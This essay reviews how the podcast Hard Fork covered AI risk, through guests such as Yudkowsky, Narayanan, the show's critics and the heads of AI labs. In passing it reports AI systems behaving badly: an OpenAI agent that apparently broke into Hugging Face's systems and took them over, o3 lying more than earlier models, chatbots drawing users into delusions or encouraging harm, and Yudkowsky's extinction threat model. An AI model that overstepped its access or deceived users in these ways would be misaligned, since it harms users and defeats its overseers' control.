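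Roose had been reading a 1940 Scientific American article that told readers not to lose sleep over atomic bombs, and he feared that stories about AI hype would leave people similarly complacent and unprepared. The comparison is a little unfair to Narayanan, who had not said that advanced AI was impossible, but it is probably the clearest explanation Roose gave on the show for why he kept returning to AGI timelines.

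Since then, Kokotajlo's view of capabilities has held up better than Narayanan's. Narayanan expected them to have increased only "a little bit" by 2027, but by October 2026 Newton and Roose were describing software that solved decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. That does not refute Narayanan's main claim, which concerns how quickly institutions change. The Hugging Face break-in is a bigger problem for his argument, which assumes that capability turns into power only through a deliberate choice. Nobody at Hugging Face had decided to give OpenAI's model control of its systems. Narayanan could reply that OpenAI had given the model too much freedom, and that this was the choice to regulate.

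Narayanan was also a sceptic the hosts could agree with on many points. That same month, Bender and Hanna (2025) criticised *AI 2027* much more harshly in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and attacked the ideology behind it. The two *Hard Fork* episodes, by contrast, gave listeners a debate between people who agreed that progress was rapid but disagreed about its consequences.

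### Yudkowsky's case for stopping

*Hard Fork* aired its strongest case for doom on 12 September 2025, in *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom*. Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is above 95 percent, was promoting his new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His interview about human extinction followed a much shorter segment on Apple, about 25 minutes long, so it also reached people who had tuned in for the new iPhones.

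He argued that nobody can reliably control a system far more intelligent than people, and that such a system would kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. He saw chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves or others as evidence that alignment already lags behind capability. He wanted an international treaty to halt further increases in AI capability and urged listeners to contact their elected representatives. He rejected violence against AI researchers, saying it would not stop development worldwide and would make a treaty harder to get.

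Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has described worry about AI risk as an apocalypse cult. Yudkowsky said on the show that such critics have no technical plan for controlling superintelligence and avoid the technical argument because they would lose it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who agrees that superintelligence is coming, but it has less force against Narayanan, who thinks the first task is to avoid giving AI that much power. Yudkowsky and Narayanan never debated the point on Hard Fork.

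### The critics' episode

In July 2025, two months before Yudkowsky's interview, the hosts spent part of *Trump Fights ‘Woke’ A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* discussing complaints about their coverage, including whether they hyped AI too much and played down its harms. The critics were Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour; Alison Gopnik, a professor at Berkeley; Douthat; Claire Leibowicz, who works on AI and media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI; and Max Read, who writes the newsletter *Read Max*.

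Merchant had already encouraged the hosts to invite more critics of AI. According to *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, Roose joked that he would do it if he could give Merchant a cattle brand reading "FEEL THE AGI". A producer later asked Merchant for a short critique. Merchant's wider work defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, as people who knew the machines were real and objected to losing their livelihoods. On that view, a sceptic can take AI's capabilities seriously and still think a show about AGI timelines neglects the workers.

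Read had made his own case that April in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). He thought AGI had no agreed definition that anyone could measure. He argued that talk of its arrival helped companies raise money and made people imagine Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch. He said journalists could drop the term without claiming that AI does not work. He also called the Times "a huge driver of this most recent AI hype cycle", but he offered no measurement, so the remark is not strong evidence of the newspaper's influence.

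His complaint about definitions applies more to Roose's column than to Kokotajlo, who had split the path to superintelligence into separate milestones partly because a single threshold explains so little. Read preferred to think of language models as something like the printing press, and recommended a paper, co-written by Gopnik, that makes this case. If the paper is right, people who forecast AGI timelines are forecasting the wrong thing.

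Read also wanted somebody to explain why AI would transform the world when crypto had not. The question was pointed because the hosts had originally pitched a crypto show. Newton had told the crypto investor Chris Dixon on *Hard Fork* that he deeply regretted trying to "keep an open mind" about crypto. In December 2024 he published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", which, according to Read's *The AI backlash backlash*, suggested that many critics were wilfully ignoring how powerful AI had become. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* then used his admission about crypto against him. The crypto comparison is a reasonable ground for doubting the hosts' judgment, but it is a poor guide to AI itself, which already had hundreds of millions of users.

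At least one listener found the hosts' answers unsatisfactory. Long, who started listening as a novice in late 2023 and learned a lot from the show, wrote in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork* (2025) that the critics had expressed his own unease. He thought the show was drifting towards boosterism and was too sure that AGI was close and would do more good than harm. In his account, the hosts used the segment to explain why they were still right, accepted almost none of the criticism, and dropped most of the points in later episodes. They had played the criticisms as voice notes, a format that tends to give the hosts the last word.

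Long is only one listener, and a disappointed one. "Boosterism" is also an odd description of hosts who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more and later gave Yudkowsky most of an episode. But his appearance does not address Merchant's or Read's criticism. The critics wanted the show to question the premise that AI is about to become immensely powerful, and a guest who says AI will kill everyone shares that premise with the AI labs.

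### The defence of AI realism

Newton and Roose made their fullest defence of their approach after leaving *Hard Fork*. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, published on 22 October 2026, they explained what they meant by AI realism and said it had guided *Hard Fork* too (Newton and Roose, 2026). They described a conversation stuck between sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, who start from the position that language models have critical flaws and will not get close to superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want government to push AI forward as quickly as possible. They placed most people somewhere in between, trying to work out what the week's news meant for them.

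The hosts place people who fear extinction at neither extreme. They promised to take these people's warnings seriously and said that those issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". In their AI realism, they therefore give more weight to safety researchers' warnings than a midpoint between doom and scepticism would, and they treat the sceptics as one of the extremes.

The hosts distinguished believing the warnings from dwelling on them. They admitted to "doomer moments" but said they had always resisted being "doomer *journalists*", because purely panicked coverage leaves people feeling hopeless. They also wanted to ask what could go right, and recalled the many listeners who had written in after being inspired to build their own software. They said they offered "considered uncertainty", because people's choices over the next few years would decide how things turned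 out.

This is a sensible answer to the charge of hype, and the warnings looked better founded after the Hugging Face break-in than in July 2025. It is a weaker answer to Read and Merchant, who mostly objected to the show's choice of central question. Newton and Roose also suggested that sceptical academics may be defending careers spent on rival approaches to AI, and that investors are defending their portfolios. They did not similarly question the motives of the people whose warnings they trust, some of whom have worked at AI labs and hold views that make their research look urgent. No published reply from Marcus or Bender has turned up.

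## Heads of AI companies as guests

Some of the people whose warnings Newton and Roose trusted had worked at AI labs, and the hosts also gave a good deal of airtime to the people who ran those labs. In his farewell post, Roose counted two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman appeared in November 2023 and June 2025, and Amodei "returns to the show" according to the notes for his February 2025 episode, so those two counts hold up. The count for Hassabis comes only from Roose. Roose left out Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who appeared in March 2023 and May 2026, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who was the guest at the 2026 live show. That makes at least ten interviews in roughly 200 episodes.

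### Sundar Pichai and the "code red"

Google proposed the first Pichai interview just after releasing Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to lukewarm reviews. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Newton said that someone he knew at Google had phoned to ask if he would like to talk.

Pichai used the interview to lower expectations of Bard and to present its weakness as the result of caution. He said Google had deliberately released one of its smaller models, which he compared to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He promised an upgrade within days.

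The hosts had wondered beforehand whether Google was slow because it was careful or because it was a huge company. They asked Pichai about a Times report that Google's management had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out, and about a "green lane" that sped up the approval of new products. Pichai said he had not issued a code red, but that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one, and that he was telling teams to move with urgency. His answer is consistent with most of the Times's report. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported both his denial and these qualifications.

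The interview took place the same week as the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Roose pointed out that Pichai could email his engineers and tell them to take a break. Pichai replied that this would achieve little if other companies carried on, and that a pause would need government involvement. When Newton asked whether AI was heading towards AGI, Pichai said it "almost doesn't matter", because AI systems would be capable of great benefit and real harm either way.

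Roose then asked Pichai how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity, a likelihood often called p(doom). Pichai spoke of "a spectrum of possibilities" and gave no number. He took hope from how many people were worried. Roose noted that this was slightly circular, since Pichai wanted people to be concerned and was less concerned because they were. Pichai answered that the way to get things wrong is by not worrying about them.

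After the interview, Newton praised Pichai's humility, and Roose sympathized with the "whiplash" Pichai felt when some people urged him to speed up and others to slow down. Both hosts were kind to Google, which had offered the interview during a disappointing launch.

In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), the hosts reminded Pichai of the answer he had given about AGI three years earlier. He explained that he had not wanted people to put off preparing just because AGI might be ten years away. This time he gave a rough timeline, saying he did not know whether AGI would take three to five years or five to ten, but that recent progress made him think it was "on the closer side".

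The hosts also asked what Google would do if it reached recursive self-improvement, when AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Pichai said that a responsible lab would consult people well beyond its own staff. "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," he added. The hosts then asked why Google sells its chips to rivals. Pichai gave a clearer forecast in this second interview but no plan, and the hosts did not ask whom he would consult or what would make Google stop.

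### Altman, two days before his removal

According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Altman proposed his first Hard Fork interview, a conversation about AI's long-term future, when Newton ran into him a few days before OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. They recorded it on Wednesday of the following week. The hosts asked about copyright, open-source development, how to build AI responsibly and how to avoid the worst outcomes.

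OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he got his job back, and he returned within days.

The interview became newly relevant when OpenAI's board fired Altman, because people wanted to know why. *The Daily* put the interview in its feed, presenting it in the *Hard Fork* episode notes as a way to "shed light" on how he had become a controversial figure inside OpenAI. As with the Bing conversation, *The Daily* brought the interview to a much larger audience than *Hard Fork* had.

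The interview did not prepare the hosts for Altman's firing. Newton wrote that it stunned him as much as anyone, and that the following days revealed "fundamental tensions" at OpenAI over how quickly to develop AI. A chief executive can talk at length about AI safety in the future without revealing that his colleagues already disagree about it, and he may not know how serious the disagreement is.

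### Amodei and the Paris summit

Amodei appeared on Hard Fork the week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so he had a product to promote as well as a warning for the public. *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) covered the model, the AI race with China, and his hopes and fears for the next two years. "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens," he said.

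Amodei was disappointed with the AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments and companies in Paris earlier that month. He advised public officials and business leaders to be careful what they said about AI, because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. "I don't want to look like a fool," he said, and he thought some people at the summit would. Reece (2025), a blogger, quoted the passage approvingly and called him the most level-headed of the AI chief executives.

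The years Amodei warned about have now come, and his warning has held up rather well. The Hugging Face break-in, which shocked many Americans, happened within the period he gave. The warning also suited his interests, because when the head of an AI lab says that leaders underestimate AI, he is also telling them how much his company matters. Amodei could be right about AI and still benefit from saying so, so knowing that he benefited gave listeners little help in judging whether he was right.

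### Altman and the lawsuit

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by training language models on its articles. Altman brought up the suit when he returned to the show in June 2025, in front of nearly 700 people at the SF Jazz Center.

Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* gives Newton's account of that evening. Backstage, Altman asked for only interesting questions. Newton told him to feel free to troll the hosts, and Altman replied, "I don't strike first. But I do strike back."

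The hosts had planned to discuss OpenAI's recent news for a few minutes before bringing out Altman and Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, but the two men walked on early, while Newton had his back to them. Someone, apparently one of the guests, said the stage crew had sent them out. Newton and Roose assumed so at first, but later concluded that nobody had sent the executives out and that they wanted to fluster the hosts.

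Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He was objecting to the Times's demand that OpenAI preserve its users' chat logs, including chats that users had asked it to delete. He said OpenAI was happy to fight the lawsuit itself but felt strongly about the logs. (The Times wanted them for a fairly obvious reason, as Newton noted: the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted text.)

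Altman then pressed Roose for his opinion of the suit. Roose asked, "Are you trying to get me fired, Sam?" and told people to read the filings. He added that "it must be really hard when someone does something with your data" against your wishes. Altman emailed the hosts that night to apologize and wrote that he had been "such an asshole", according to the *Hard Fork* recording.

The interview was better than its opening suggested. One host complained that OpenAI's o3 model lied more than its predecessors. In reply, Altman admitted to a mild alignment failure in a product he was selling. He said the problem had got slightly worse since o1, and that OpenAI had still been learning how to align "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

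The hosts also raised reports that ChatGPT had drawn some users into conspiracy theories and mystical experiences. Altman said OpenAI tried to redirect such conversations and suggest professional help. One host proposed a plain warning that the user is not talking to God. Altman agreed there should be many warnings, but said OpenAI did not yet know how to reach users close to a psychotic episode.

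The hosts asked the two executives about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lightcap said OpenAI worked with every kind of business and had seen no evidence of this. One host said listeners had written in to report that they had just lost their jobs as junior programmers. Altman accepted that there would be real pain, but expected better jobs to replace the lost ones and entry-level workers to do best of all.

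Roose asked Altman why he had told Congress in 2023 that AI needed more regulation but now supported overriding state AI laws. Altman said a patchwork of state laws would be a mess, and that he had become jaded, or something like it, about whether lawmakers could keep up with the technology. He still wanted some rules for "the really risky capabilities".

Other outlets mostly left out these answers. PC Gamer compared the executives' entrance to professional wrestling and put Roose's retort about data in its headline. Picciano, in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman versus The New York Times*, reposted a news report about how Altman had turned the conversation to the lawsuit. Ticong (2025) highlighted business and litigation in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls Microsoft Partnership ‘Wonderfully Good,’ Criticizes NYT’s Data Demand*. Newton's own list of takeaways covered jobs and regulation but left out the exchange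 about psychosis.

Coverage of Pichai's first interview also favoured company news. Little of what the guests said about risk in these five interviews seems to have spread beyond the show. Search Engine Journal did report Pichai's assurance that Google would be both bold and responsible, and a personal blog repeated Amodei's remark about looking like a fool. The headlines were about a code red and a lawsuit, so people who saw only those missed the discussions of risk that regular listeners heard.

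### The hosts' conflicts of interest

Near the start of the 2025 live show, Newton and Roose disclosed their conflicts of interest, a practice they called a "grand Hard Fork tradition". Newton's boyfriend, now his fiancé, worked at Anthropic, and Roose worked for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. When Altman brought up the lawsuit, Roose said that the hosts were not involved in it and did not speak for the Times, and Newton pointed out that he was only an independent contractor there.

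The hosts disclose a good deal more than most podcasts do. They played the disclosures for laughs, though, and a listener who hears the same joke every week may stop thinking about what it means. Both conflicts could bias the hosts towards Anthropic, because Newton has a personal reason to wish it well and Roose's employer is at odds with its biggest rival, OpenAI. This doesn't show that they favoured Anthropic, but it is a reason to examine the Anthropic interviews more closely than the OpenAI ones, where the argument took place in public.

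The lawsuit also limited what the hosts could discuss. Roose could not give his opinion on whether AI companies may train on other people's writing without permission, which is one of the main disputes about the industry. The problem continued after the show ended. By 2026, according to StationLM, the Times was also suing Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its running commentary on the case, OpenAI lists filings up to October 2026 and complains that the newspaper demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations.

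The hosts did not mention advertisers in their disclosures that night. The recorded episode opens with an advertisement for IBM's business AI.

### Whether access softened the coverage

Journalists who depend on powerful people for interviews have a reason to go easy on them. No named critic seems to have argued, with evidence, that *Hard Fork*'s hosts for that reason let AI labs tell the public how dangerous AI is and who should deal with it. Read and Merchant came closest, but they objected to hype and the choice of subject.

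The interviews supply some evidence for it. Google offered an interview with Pichai when Bard needed help, Altman chose the broad subject of his first conversation, and Amodei appeared in the week of a product launch. All three presented powerful AI as more or less inevitable and their own companies as careful builders of it. The hosts sometimes did not challenge vague answers, as when they asked Pichai for a plan for self-improving AI and he proposed consultation.

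There is also evidence against it. By June 2025 both hosts had written critically about OpenAI, and Altman came back anyway. Newton criticized him in a column about that night, recalling that Altman had once answered to a board with a wider range of views on safety and concluding that "the only rules he is playing by these days are his own". The labs also had no single account of risk for the hosts to spread. Lightcap flatly rejected Amodei's forecast about jobs, and listeners learned of the disagreement because the hosts asked about it.

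The hosts also interviewed people with reason to criticize the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind *AI 2027*, appeared at least twice. In August 2026 the hosts discussed the state of alignment with Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These guests probably made the show's account of risk more alarming than the one executives would have given.

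Roose answered the worry about access with advice from Floyd Norris, a former Times columnist, who had told him that reporters earn respect from the people they cover "not by being a cheerleader but by being accurate", and by being fair even to those they criticize. Newton defended the Altman interview on more practical grounds. He wrote that he had learned something from it, whereas he had forgotten plenty of bland interviews with technology executives by the time he left the stage.

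The hosts have since made a more specific promise, in an email promoting *Machine Gods*, to break down what AI companies are actually doing rather than just what the companies say, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They also said they planned to talk to researchers trying to make AI smarter, executives betting their companies on it and entrepreneurs hoping to profit. All three groups have a stake in AI's success. The second episode, with the two safety researchers OpenAI had fired, suggests that the guests will be more varied than the email implies.

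### Friendlier podcasts

A lab head who disliked *Hard Fork*'s questions could give interviews elsewhere. In December 2026, *Columbia Journalism Review* described several podcasts by and for AI insiders, some of which have a direct financial interest in the industry.

The four venture capitalists who host *All-In* call it the world's number one podcast and favour rapid, unregulated AI development. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later *All-In* released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" David Sacks, a host and an ally of Donald Trump, said Coxon had brought no new evidence and that it was "all just vibes". Another host suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the industry.

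OpenAI bought *TBPN*, a business-minded show, in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its hosts stay close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want from regulation. After the Hugging Face break-in, co-host Jordi Hays said that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*, which presents AI's future as utopian.

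Dwarkesh Patel has no comparable owner, but Columbia Journalism Review complains that he approaches AI with "wide-eyed wonder" and cares more about how it works than about its consequences. When discussing the break-in, he said that OpenAI's agent turning an internal system into a message board was like Philip II of Macedon assembling an army.

The New York Times, which owned *Hard Fork*, was suing two of the companies whose heads came on as guests, which makes the show an unlikely mouthpiece for the industry. Its producers could also offer those guests the Times's general audience, which the insider shows could not. It is unclear how much larger that audience was, because Patel's podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers but there is no reliable comparable figure for *Hard Fork*.
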